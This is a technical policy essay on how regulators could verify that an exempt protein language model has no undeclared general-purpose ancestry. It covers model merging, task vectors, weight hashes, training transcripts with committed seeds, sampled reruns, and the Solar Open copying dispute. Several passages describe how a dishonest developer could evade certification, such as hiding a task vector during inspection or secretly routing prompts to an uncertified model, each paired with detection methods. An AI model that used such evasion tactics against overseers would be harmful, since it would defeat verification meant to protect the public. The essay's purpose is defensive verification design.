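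Subtracting a task vector from a model's weights weakens the model's ability at that task. In the largest CLIP model tested, subtraction reduced average accuracy on the chosen tasks from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, while accuracy on an unrelated set of photographs fell only from 75.5 to 72.9 percent.

The closest published parallel to A is in *Chat Vector*, by Huang, Li and colleagues (2023). They further trained Llama 2, an open general model from Meta with 13 billion weights, on 3.1 billion tokens, mostly news, reference works and other documents in Traditional Chinese. Then they subtracted the original Llama 2's weights from those of Meta's chat version and added the difference to their Chinese model. GPT-4 graded the resulting model's answers to 80 questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

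The Chinese model scored 7.03 with the chat vector, 6.13 after ordinary fine-tuning on about 80,000 example questions and answers, and 7.37 with both. On a second Chinese version of Llama, fine-tuning scored higher than the vector, 7.58 to 7.07. Adding the vector isn't always the best method, but it gave a model conversational ability without any further training.

A's developer could try the same thing with G's chat vector. It might work less well, because A's protein run was about 27 times as long as the Chinese run, and proteins are less like English than Chinese is.

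Merging can also combine models that take different kinds of input. *Bring Reason to Vision* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) merged LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with several models that other developers had fine-tuned on mathematics. The mathematics models and the language part of LLaVA all descend from Llama 3. Each merge gave LLaVA's changes from Llama 3 a weight of 0.9 and one mathematics model's changes a weight of 0.1, and left the parts of LLaVA that process images unchanged. With the best mathematics model, LLaVA's score on the mathematical questions in one test rose from 25.4 to 28.9 percent, but its score on the general questions fell from 51.7 to 48.7 percent. Another image model, Idefics2, gained little, and most of the mathematics models tried didn't help it.

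Researchers already merge scientific models that were fine-tuned from a general model. *ES-Merging* (2026) combines three specialized biological models, including one for molecules and one for cells, all fine-tuned from the same general Llama model. So an application like C's is quite plausible.

### When relatives fail to merge

Merging can fail even when the models share an ancestor. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) found that some combinations of tasks ruin the merged model whichever merging method researchers use. Collapse was most likely when the models represented their inputs in incompatible ways, and conflict between their weight changes was a poor predictor of it. Merging a model trained on proteins with one trained on conversation might well cause this kind of collapse.

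Longer fine-tuning can also make two models harder to merge. Researchers often measure how well models merge by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss along the straight line between their weights minus the average loss of the two models. A barrier near zero means that every mixture along that line works about as well as the originals. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that the barrier between descendants of one model grew with longer fine-tuning but remained moderate even for heavily overtrained ones. Those models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which limits how far the weights can move. A's developer trained all the weights, so the barrier between A and chat-tuned G could be higher.

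If G and its chat version are available, an inspector can test this by adding the chat vector to A at several strengths and checking whether the resulting model can hold a conversation.

### Why unrelated models usually don't merge

Suppose two developers train networks from different random weights to calculate x − y for positive numbers x and y. Each network has two neurons, which are units that combine their inputs and pass on the result. In the first network, neuron 1 takes x as input and neuron 2 takes y. In the second, the inputs are swapped.

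| | Neuron 1 reads | Neuron 2 reads | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | x | y | neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
| Second network | y | x | neuron 2 − neuron 1 |
| Average | ½x + ½y | ½x + ½y | 0 |

Both networks are correct, but their average always outputs zero, because the two output weights are 1 and −1 in the first network and −1 and 1 in the second. If the developer first swaps the neurons in the second network, along with their output weights, the two networks become identical and averaging leaves them unchanged.

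Real networks have far more neurons and no labels showing which ones match. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reports that ResNet50, a common image network, has about 10^55,109 equivalent orderings of its neurons. Training from a new random start will almost certainly produce a different ordering. The two sets of weights then lie in separate low-loss regions, with a high loss barrier between them.

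Descendants of one checkpoint avoid this problem because their neurons already have the same functions when their training diverges. Sharing only the random starting weights may not be enough, since those neurons don't have functions yet. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a 2020 result in which networks that started from the same partly trained weights merged well. It also notes that image models seem easier to align than language models.

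### What alignment methods have achieved

Ainsworth and colleagues wrote programs that search for a good reordering. The fastest one compares only the weights and takes seconds to a few minutes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it removed the barrier between two independently trained networks, provided they were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, the barrier fell by 67 percent.

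Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) report in *BUMP* that barriers remain large after reordering in networks of one or two times the standard width.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to align because reordering neurons isn't enough. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) also allowed rotations of the model's internal coordinates and trained the alignment on the models' own data. They tested this method on two small GPT-2-style language models, each with six layers.

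| Method | Loss barrier |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 4.35 |
| Matching the weights | 1.57 |
| Trained alignment | 0.41 |

If the losses are in the usual units, plain averaging multiplied perplexity by about 77 at the worst point, and trained alignment multiplied it by about 1.5. But both models had learned from the same collection of books, so the merger combined two models with the same abilities. The alignment also took a twentieth as many passes through the data as the original training. If that proportion held for a model like G, alignment would use around 1.5×10^23 FLOP, three times as much as A's protein run, and a regulator who monitors compute could notice it.

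Models trained on different data are a closer match to D and G. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) look for an ordering of neurons in which each network's signals have little effect on the other's weights, rather than matching similar neurons. This lets both networks work side by side in the merged network. They trained one image network on five of the CIFAR-10 categories and another on the other five. The merged network was 83.25 percent accurate, compared with 65.31 percent for an earlier alignment method and 79.51 percent for running both networks and averaging their outputs.

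Regulators should watch this result most closely, because the method doesn't need the two models to have learned similar things. So far it works on small image classifiers, with the best result at 16 times the standard width. Ito and colleagues leave language models to future work.

### Language models from different families

*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) calls direct merging across families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral "ill-posed" because their weight layouts and internal coordinates differ. It proposes matching the models' functional parts instead of individual weights.

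Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, transferred weights between models of different sizes. They ran the same text through a large model and a small one, recorded how strongly each neuron responded, and used the correlations to match each neuron in the small model to a combination of neurons in the large one. They then used these matches to convert the large model's weights and mixed them into the small model's most active neurons. The method worked best when the large model's weights made up between 5 and 15 percent of the mix.

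Merging an 8-billion-weight Llama into a Malaysian model with a billion weights raised the smaller model's score on humanities questions from 42.3 to 46.2 percent without further training, and to 48.8 percent with it. In medicine, average accuracy stayed at about 46 percent until the researchers trained the merged model.

The size of the source made little difference. After the extra training, the Malaysian model scored 47.7 percent when the source had one billion weights and 49.2 percent when it had 32 billion. If merging passed on most of what the source could do, the larger source should have helped much more.

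Some evidence suggests that merging is easier than this. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) put different Qwen models into a common layout and took a plain weighted average, which worked more often than expected. But these models all belong to one family and can already read and write.

Other researchers move only a task vector to a model with different pre-training. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) reorders the vector to match the new model's neurons, while *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses rotations and can also handle models of different widths. These methods would let a developer carry a fine-tuned skill over to a new release, but the new model must already have the general ability that the skill builds on.

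### Why D is a poor target

D started from random weights and was trained only on proteins, so averaging its weights with G's would combine unrelated neurons. D's vocabulary also contains no English words. Adding G's chat vector to D wouldn't give it much English either, because the vector is only the difference between G's weights before and after chat tuning, and G learned English earlier, in pre-training.

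Cui and colleagues' method also seems unlikely to work. It translates the small model's internal signals into the large model's coordinates, applies the large model's weights, and translates the result back. D has presumably never formed internal signals for English grammar or computer code, so there would be nothing to translate. *Will it Merge?* (2026) supports this indirectly, since it found that a fine-tuned skill survives merging better when the base model already performed well on the task.

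A check on starting weights therefore also helps guard against merging. If D's weights really were random at the start, the developer can't at present add much general ability to D by averaging, before or after certification. A's weights don't provide this protection. The conclusion about D could change with new research, so a regulator should review it regularly, for example by trying the newest merging methods on a pair of models like D and G.

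### Joining models without averaging

The obstacle disappears if a developer keeps both sets of weights and connects the models. In principle, the developer could even put them in one file. If one layer of D has the weights W_D and the matching layer of G has W_G, the combined layer is

| | D's signals | G's signals |
|---|---|---|
| **D's half** | W_D | 0 |
| **G's half** | 0 | W_G |

The zeros keep the two halves apart, so each calculates what it did before, as long as the developer also keeps the steps between layers separate. The result looks like a single model that is twice as wide, but it contains all of G.

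In practice, developers use smaller connections. Chen and colleagues describe a typical image-and-language model as a vision tower that processes the image, a language model, and a projector that converts the tower's output into signals the language model can use. D could take the place of the vision tower, and G could be the language model. The molecular specialist in *ES-Merging* has a similar structure, with encoders that process molecules and a projector that connects them to Llama.

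A cross-attention link is an alternative to the projector. It adds layers at several points in the calculation, and through them one model takes in relevant information from the other's internal signals. The developer has to train the link but can freeze both models.

A developer can also add G's layers to D as experts. Some models contain several versions of the same layer, called experts, and a small router sends each token to some of them. Adding G's layers this way would require trained converters between the two models' coordinates. A simpler option is a router that sends every English prompt to G and every protein to D, which needs no converters and little or no training.

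An adapter is different because it is usually small. For example, LoRA might add two tables of 10,000 by 16 weights to a layer of 10,000 by 10,000 weights. That is 320,000 new weights for every 100 million old ones, or 0.32 percent. On the earlier estimate of 2 to 4 bits per weight, such an adapter could store at most about 0.3 percent as much as a model of G's size. It couldn't turn D into G, but on A it would only have to bring back ability already in A's weights.

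The danger in joining D to G is that the developer could present the combined system as the exempt protein model and keep training or selling it under D's certificate. The merge itself adds little general ability that G lacked.

### Changes after certification

Adding a task vector takes little more arithmetic than C's averaging. For a model with 100 billion weights, one of the H100 chips described earlier could do the arithmetic in under a thousandth of a second. Reading the files takes longer because each is about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The whole job still takes only minutes, so no compute limit or chip log would reveal it.

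A dishonest applicant could also subtract a task vector before the inspection to make an ability look weak, keep the vector, and add it back afterwards. This would restore the original model exactly, apart from rounding. A relearning test might still detect what remains of G, but a test of the model's answers might not.

Even D's random start is no protection against replacement. If λ = 1 and the "task vector" is G − D, then

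D + (G − D) = G.

The developer has swapped one file for another. The difficulty of merging D with G matters only if the developer wants to keep D's protein ability in the same weights.

The table compares changes a developer could make after certification. The entries for A and D are judgments based on the evidence above and the relearning experiments.

| Change | Training needed | General ability in A | General ability in D | Changes the certified weights file |
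|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add G's chat vector | None | Likely to increase | Little effect at present | Yes |
| Add a LoRA adapter in a separate file | Some | Likely to increase | Little effect | No |
| Link the model to G | Some | Full access to G's | Full access to G's | No |
| Put a router in front of the model and G | Little or none | Full access to G's | Full access to G's | No |
| Continue training on general text | Some for A, much more for D | Returns quickly | Grows slowly | Yes |
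| Replace the file with G | None | G's | G's | Yes |

A certificate that fixes only the main weights file would miss the three changes that leave it untouched.

### Fixing the approved weights with a hash

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 64 characters whether the file is a paragraph or a 200-gigabyte model. Changing a single weight from 0.80 to 0.81 produces a completely different code, and no one knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If the inspector calculates the hash of the weights that passed the tests and prints it on the certificate, anyone with a copy of the model can check within minutes whether its weights are the approved ones.

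The hash should cover everything that determines what the system does: the main weights, adapters, attached encoders, the vocabulary, the router and the code that connects them. The inspector can hash each file separately and then hash the list of those hashes. If a later check fails, the separate hashes will show which file changed.

A hash can't measure the size or importance of a change. Reordering D's neurons or saving its weights in a new format would change the hash but not the model's behavior. Developers also often round weights to fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, which changes nearly every number and may slightly affect the answers. To avoid needless applications, the certificate could name a few permitted conversions. The inspector would run each conversion program on the approved file and record the hash of the result.

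A hash also gives no information about ancestry. If a copy's hash doesn't match, finding out whether the copy contains part of G requires comparing weights or outputs.

### Checking the copy in use

A developer could keep the approved file for inspections and run another model for customers. An inspector should therefore hash the weights on the machines that serve customers, preferably without notice and from the chips' memory, since the files on disk may not be the ones in use. Some recent server chips can also sign a statement about the software they have loaded. If that software hashes the weights before it runs them, the inspector can check the signature remotely. This only works if the regulator trusts the chip maker and has checked the software.

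Another option is to send test prompts through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers with those of a reference copy. Suppose the developer secretly sends a fraction f of requests to another model, and the inspector would recognise every answer from it. The chance that n random tests catch at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the developer diverts 1 percent of requests to a second model, 300 tests have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one diverted request. This assumes that the developer can't recognise the tests and diverts requests at random. A router that sends only English to the second model would pass any number of protein tests, so the inspector must also include English questions, computer code and mixed prompts. The same model normally produces slightly different probabilities on different types of chip, so the inspector should first measure these differences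 on known copies.

### Approval after a change

An exemption should define a change by its result, whether or not the change involved training. A rule that requires approval only after new training could miss C's averaging, which may not count as a training run under the MIRI draft. A drafter could write, "This exemption covers only the files whose hashes appear on the certificate. Any other weights, and any system that connects the certified weights to another model, need a new certificate."

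Taken literally, this would burden honest developers. D's developer might want to add newly measured sequences every month, and repeating every test each time would take weeks. A shorter procedure would be enough if the developer starts from the certified file, trains only on data from approved databases, and submits the code and the new hash. The inspector could repeat a sample of the training steps and save the relearning test for larger updates. Merging with or connecting to an uncertified model should always lead to a full review. Ainsworth and colleagues likewise recommend a thorough audit of any merged model before deployment.

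None of this controls a model once the developer has published its weights. Users can check the hash to see whether they have the original, but no inspector can stop them from changing their own copies. Before approving publication, the inspector should therefore try two changes that take little compute, adding task vectors from models that are probably related to it and training a small adapter on general text. If either change turns the protein model into a working chatbot, the developer shouldn't publish the weights under the exemption.

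## Verifying the declared training history

The tests so far examine finished models, and a good result still leaves some doubt. D's relearning ratio was close to 1, for example, but developers can train a model to relearn slowly. D's developer can offer stronger evidence by keeping records during training and letting an examiner check them afterwards.

A developer could invent a training history. For example, it could take a fully trained model, present its weights as the random starting weights, and declare that no training took place. The records are only worth checking if the developer had to commit to some of them before it knew how the training would turn out.

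### Training transcripts

Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that developers keep a training transcript for every large run, containing the data in order of use, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) then designed tests for such transcripts in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* and tried them on small language models.

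D has 100 billion weights, so its 5×10^22 FLOP correspond to about 83 billion tokens. If its developer divides the tokens into 10,000 segments and saves a 200-gigabyte checkpoint of the weights after each, the checkpoints take up 2 petabytes. Rerunning a segment also requires the optimizer's state, the running averages that many training programs use to calculate the next step, so the total is higher. The examiner needs only a hash of each checkpoint, and 10,000 hashes fit in less than a megabyte.

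### Committing before training

For D, the procedure could work as follows.

1. Before training, the developer sends the regulator a hash of every data record and of the code and settings. The regulator records the time.
2. The regulator replies with a random number.
3. A published program combines this number with the data hashes to make a seed. From the seed it generates D's starting weights and the order of the data.
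4. The developer trains D and sends the regulator a hash of each checkpoint as soon as it exists.
5. The examiner regenerates the starting weights, reruns some of the segments, and confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in the application.

The seed comes from a formula by Choi and colleagues:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the data records, and r is the random number. Changing one letter of one protein changes the seed, which changes every starting weight and the order of all the data. The developer therefore can't replace some of the data later and keep the rest of the transcript.

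In the original version, the developer chooses r, so it can run several experiments on the same data. Because r has 32 bits, there are about 4.3 billion possible starts. Choi and colleagues argue informally that none of them is likely to lead to a particular set of final weights, but they admit that the argument fails for some simple models. If the regulator chooses r after receiving the hashes, neither side controls the start alone and the argument matters less. This also prevents a student model from starting with its teacher's random weights.

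### The first checkpoint

In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the examiner regenerates the starting weights from the seed and rejects the whole transcript if the first checkpoint doesn't match. This takes almost no computing and is the most direct test of whether a model inherited its weights. According to Shavit, requiring a known random number generator and a short seed also prevents a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the last one ended.

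Applicant A fails this test because no seed will generate G's trained weights. To pass, A's developer would have to submit G's transcript as well, and the examiner would see that most of the training data was general text.

An honest fine-tuning run also fails when examined alone. The developer who fine-tuned ESM-2 on enzymes, for example, didn't start from random weights. But an examiner can join the transcript of that run to the transcript of ESM-2's training if the run's first checkpoint has the same hash as ESM-2's last. Choi and colleagues allow for something similar when data arrive in batches, with the developer making a new seed for each batch and continuing from the current weights. An examiner could follow such a chain back to a random start if every developer kept a transcript.

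The regulator also has to specify exactly how to generate the weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that a standard random-number function could give different results for long inputs even with the same seed, and wrote a replacement for the training step that used it. If the regulator doesn't specify the program, an honest developer could fail verification because of a software quirk.

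A correct first checkpoint doesn't show that the developer trained from it, so the examiner should always rerun the opening segment to confirm that it leads to the second checkpoint. The last checkpoint must also match the model that the regulator is certifying. C fails this check because its weights came from averaging, and no training segment leads to them.

### Rerunning segments

To check a segment, the examiner loads the checkpoint before it, trains on the declared records, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. For example, suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

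Choi and colleagues therefore accept a small error, defined as

error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance from the previous checkpoint.

The distance between two checkpoints is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. If the reported weights moved 10 units during the segment, the rerun moved 10.2, and the two results are 0.4 apart, the error is 0.4 divided by the average movement of 10.1, or about 4 percent. The examiner can set the limit for this error by rerunning honestly reported segments several times to see how much the results differ.

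Rerunning every segment would be too expensive, because a government would need as much computing power for audits as all developers use for training. It can rerun a random sample instead. If a fraction f of the segments is false, the chance that n random reruns include at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)^n, the same formula as for test prompts. With 1 percent of segments false, 100 reruns have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and 300 reruns have about a 95 percent chance. For D, 300 segments are 3 percent of the run, or about a day on the sixteen chips that trained it. Rerunning the same number of shorter segments takes less computing power, but the developer has to store more checkpoints.

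Random sampling works less well if only a few segments are false. If one segment out of 10,000 is false, a sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including it. The examiner should therefore always check the opening segment, and tests that take less compute are useful for checking all the others.

### Cheaper tests for every segment

One such test measures how far the weights moved in each segment. If a transcript switches from one training run to another, the weights usually move much further in the segment where the switch happens than in neighbouring ones, and the examiner can rerun that segment.

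Another test uses the fact that models briefly do better on data they have just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this memorization as

average loss on held-out data − loss on a training record.

If the loss is 2.50 on held-out proteins and 2.44 on a protein from the latest segment, the memorization is 0.06. On average, a record's memorization should rise at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained it.

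The examiner can use this to test the data order. They measure the rise for a sample of records from across the whole data set and find the median. If a segment is unrelated to the checkpoint that supposedly followed it, each of its records has about a 50 percent chance of being above the median. If 70 out of 100 are above it, the probability of such a high count by luck is about 1 in 25,000, so the model probably trained on that segment.

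The full set of tests uses four samples, each equal to 1 percent of the data. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same record, so the total, excluding reruns, is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3 percent of the training compute.

Choi and colleagues mainly tested a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and confirmed the memorization effect in models with up to a billion. The effect was clearer in larger models but weakened toward the end of training. They didn't test any models trained on scientific data. Protein databases contain many nearly identical sequences, which could make it harder to tell records the model has seen from records it hasn't, so a regulator should first try the test on a protein model whose training history is known.

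Choi and colleagues call the tests an opening proposal and don't claim that they are provably secure. The tests can also miss small additions of undeclared data and small direct changes to the weights. The committed seed doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the training data don't exist until the model produces them. Shavit suggests that examiners keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a dishonest developer can't know every test it has to pass.

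### Linking the transcript to the machines

A consistent transcript may still describe a different run from the one that took place on the developer's chips. Shavit proposes that software built into each chip interrupt it at random times and save a hash of the weights in its memory. The developer must then provide a transcript that accounts for every hash. But by 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features this method needs.

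*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't depend on the chips. The inspector hashes and timestamps all data entering or leaving a data centre, and the developer must later show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. This could help verify D's lineage, because a copy of G is 200 gigabytes, while D's protein sequences take up about 83 gigabytes at one byte per amino acid. If much more than 83 gigabytes entered the data centre before D's run, the developer would have to explain it.

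A training service can also keep the records itself. With *AIBoMGen* (2026), a developer submits a model, a data set and settings to a platform, which trains the model and issues a signed record with hashes of the inputs and results. So far the platform supports only classification and prediction tasks on tables and images, so it is far from being able to handle a model like D.

### Exact replay and cryptographic proofs

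Srivastava and colleagues later tried to remove the need for an error limit by having the developer calculate with extra digits and round the result after each layer. Two machines can still round in opposite directions when a number lies almost halfway between two values, so the developer logs the direction it rounded each such number and the auditor copies it. In their tests, the auditor needed at most about 25 corrections per training step, and the weights matched exactly on three types of Nvidia chip.

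Exact matches also make disputes easier to settle. If the auditor's final hash differs from the developer's, they compare hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the part that contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 10,000 checkpoints, 14 comparisons are enough to find the first segment on which they disagree, and a judge has to rerun only that segment. But the auditor must first repeat the whole run, and the method doesn't yet cover training spread across many machines, as D's would be.

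*Verde* (2025) describes a similar system, in which at least two servers run the same training program and a referee resolves any difference between their results. The system includes a library of standard operations that produce identical results on different hardware, including all the operations needed for the Llama family of language models.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince an examiner that a calculation is correct without the examiner repeating it or seeing the data or weights. Kaizen, one of several such systems compared in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image network with 10.1 million weights. If D trained on a million tokens per step, it would take 83,000 steps. Even if each step were no harder to prove than one for the image network, which is one ten-thousandth of D's size, the proofs would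 take Kaizen 2.3 years.

Two newer systems handle larger models by proving less. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves fine-tuning steps for small LoRA adapters on models with up to 13 billion weights. The original model stays frozen, and the proof doesn't show where its weights came from. Liang and colleagues prove only how well a finished model scores on text that the examiner chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. They warn against reading the result as a guarantee of provenance.

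| Method | What it checks | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Starting weights, data and data order, approximately | 124 million weights for reruns, 1 billion for memorization | 1.3% of training compute, plus reruns |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Every step, exactly | 117 million | 1.2 to 1.4 times normal training time for the developer, 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor |
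| *Verde* | Every step, exactly | Operations for the Llama family | 2 to 10 times the original computation in total |
| Kaizen, as reported by Liang and colleagues | Every step, without revealing data | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |
| Liao and colleagues | LoRA steps on a frozen model | 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step with one training example, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments |
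| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score | 13 billion | About 131 seconds per test, estimated from the cost of its parts |

Committed seeds and sampled reruns are the only practical choice in the table for a model of D's size, but no one has published a test at that scale.

### What inspectors would see under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires developers to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. The report includes all the training code and data, and the treaty's technical body can ask for any other documents about the run. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be present at the training facility and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. During training, the technical body can request checkpoints and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

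Inspectors could use these powers to establish much of A's lineage. They could ask where the starting weights file came from and request the first checkpoint. They would have a reason to ask, because a lower limit applies to models that predate the agreement. But the draft doesn't require the developer to state the origin of the starting weights or to commit to a seed. An exemption should require both, so that disclosure doesn't depend on an inspector thinking to ask.

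B's training history is harder to verify. G generated B's protein records, but that wasn't a training run, so this article didn't require anyone to report it. Another article covers operators' use of large groups of chips for any purpose, and it allows inspectors to require declarations of all workloads and to rerun them. If G generated the records at a monitored facility, the declarations should include that work.

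A small model trained in a run below the reporting limit could become the starting point for a larger one with no official record of the data used to train the small model. An exemption would therefore have to require training transcripts for every ancestor, including those too small to report.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include some form of cryptographic proof of training, and three include reruns of declared work. The MIRI draft includes reruns but no proof of training. So a drafter who borrows from these proposals will often have to add the rules on transcripts.

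### Models without records

A developer cannot commit to a random seed for a training run that has already finished. This limitation affects most existing scientific models, including ESM-2 and Evo 2, and any model trained before the exemption takes effect.

Good documentation still helps. The developers of Pythia, a family of small language models, published checkpoints and the exact order of the training data, which let Choi and colleagues run their memorization tests afterwards. An examiner could run such tests on a protein model with similar records, and could also rerun segments of its training. But nobody would have supervised the developer's choice of starting weights, so the evidence that they were random would be weaker.

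Training the model again under supervision would show whether the declared history is true. This is reasonable for D, whose run takes five weeks on sixteen chips. For Evo 2, it would take about four and a half years on the same chips, and because Evo 2 is over the MIRI draft's limit, a government might have to grant a special permit to find out whether the model qualifies for the exemption.

A cheaper option is a register of old models that the regulator has examined once, using whatever records survive and a relearning test. Each entry would include the hash of the weights and the quality of the evidence. Developers could then start from a registered model without proving its history again. If there are no records and the test is inconclusive, the register should list the ancestry as unknown.

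### Data that a model may have written

A transcript can show which files a model trained on, but not who or what wrote them. For example, B's developer could commit to G's protein records, accept the regulator's random number, train honestly and pass every rerun.

Reruns do help if a teacher took part in the training itself. If the code queries a second model for probabilities or scores, the examiner can't repeat the segment without that model. On computers with no outside connection, the rerun would fail if the teacher was undeclared.

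*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that, where rules limit synthetic data, inspectors could use AI-text detectors on data that already existed when training began. These detectors look for patterns in language, which amino acid sequences don't contain. Someone could build a detector for generated proteins, but it would have to distinguish them from unusual natural ones, and its error rate would need testing on both.

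Tracing records back to the laboratory is safer than relying on archive identifiers alone. The examiner could draw a random sample of records and ask for the raw sequencing output, date and source organism of each. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for segments, but the examiner also has to recognise any generated records in the sample. Old records often lack raw files, so the applicant should list untraceable records separately to let the regulator decide how many to allow.

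### Trade secrets and patient data

Choi and colleagues propose a method that requires the developer to show the examiner its data, code and weights. A drug company may refuse to protect its trade secrets, and a hospital may have no right to share its patients' genomes.

Shavit suggests running the checks on a small group of computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The developer first gives the examiner only hashes of its files, then later loads the files themselves onto these computers, which check them against the hashes, run the tests and report the results. The examiner never needs to see the raw data. But the computers must be able to repeat parts of the original training, which could be expensive if the developer used unusual hardware.

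The MIRI draft relies more on supervised access. Inspectors can review the files at the training facility, but the operator logs what they open, and they can't take storage devices away. Scher and colleagues intend these rules to protect health information and trade secrets, among other things. For patient data, I think Shavit's arrangement is better, because supervision doesn't prevent an inspector from reading a patient's genome on site.

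Hashing each patient's record separately lets the developer reveal a few records for checking and keep the rest private. If a patient withdraws consent and the hospital deletes the record, its hash can remain in the transcript, so the examiner can still regenerate the seed and the starting weights. The segment that used the record is no longer fully repeatable, so the examiner should note the deletion and rerun another segment instead.

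## Comparing weights and outputs to find undeclared ancestry

Some applicants will have no training records, and others will have records that an examiner doesn't trust. The examiner can still look for evidence of ancestry in the finished model, because its weights and outputs tend to keep patterns from its ancestors. Researchers call these patterns fingerprints. To use one, an examiner has to know how similar two unrelated models can be, and a public dispute in South Korea showed how easy it is to misjudge this.

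### The Solar Open dispute

On 30 December 2025, the start-up Upstage presented its model Solar Open 100B in the government competition that later excluded Naver. Two days later, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

Ko's evidence came from the models' LayerNorm weights. A LayerNorm step keeps the signals between layers within a steady range and then multiplies each signal by its own weight. Ko compared the two models' lists of these weights by their cosine similarity:

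cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

A cosine of 1 means that the lists are proportional. The press reported a similarity of 96.8 percent in some parts of the models, and Sionic's later analysis gives 0.99.

Similarity between two models' LayerNorm weights does not prove copying, because these weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, which makes almost any two lists of them look alike. Here is an invented example with four weights from each of two unrelated models.

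| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Second model | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First model minus its mean | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Second model minus its mean | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The cosine of the first two rows is 4.00 ÷ 4.04, or 0.99, although the ups and downs in one list are unrelated to those in the other. The cosine of the last two rows, which statisticians call the Pearson correlation, is 0.

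Sionic made the same correction in *solar vs glm*, a revision of its original analysis. Subtracting the means reduced the similarity between Solar Open and GLM from 0.99 to about 0.01. An unrelated model, Phi, scored about 0.02, while INTELLECT, which descends from GLM, scored about 1.0. Sionic withdrew its earlier technical conclusion.

### Upstage's rebuttal

Upstage had already replied at a public session on 2 January. According to Asiae's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, called the LayerNorm result a statistical illusion and presented a Pearson analysis that found no match.

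Kim also pointed out that the LayerNorm weights make up only about 0.0004 percent of the model, but this is a weaker argument. Solar Open has 102 billion weights, so 0.0004 percent is about 400,000 of them, and a real match across that many would be very strong evidence. Kim also claimed that the rest of the model is different, but the small share doesn't show this.

Kim also cited the low overlap between the two models' vocabularies. Solar Open shares only about 80,000 of its 196,000 tokens, or 41 percent, with GLM, whereas related vocabularies usually overlap by more than 70 percent. But a developer can replace a model's vocabulary and keep its other layers, as the Polish HerBERT project did, so a low overlap doesn't rule out inheritance.

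The training records were more useful. KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage showed logs, checkpoints and a loss curve that started high and fell gradually, as expected from random starting weights. A model that began as GLM would have started with a lower loss because it could already predict text well.

Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before checking the claim further, according to Asiae's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Ko had also argued that the two models had nearly identical structures and training code. Kim replied that Zhipu hadn't published its training code, so Upstage couldn't have used it. The structures are similar, and Upstage writes in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) that it stayed close to the proven designs of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But a design contains no trained weights, so there is no reason for an exemption to forbid copying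 one.

The next model in the series did inherit weights. Upstage states in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it took about 2.3 percent of the new model's 250 billion weights, or nearly 6 billion, from Solar Open 1. An examiner who compared the models without reading the report could mistake this declared transfer for a hidden one.

A few comparisons with unrelated models would have made Ko's mistake obvious. An examiner should always run the same measurement on several unrelated models and at least one known descendant.

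### Matching weights before comparing them

LayerNorm weights are convenient to compare because there are so few of them. Most other methods use the large weight matrices, where neuron order is a problem, as it is in merging, because comparing them position by position would miss a copy whose neurons had been reordered.

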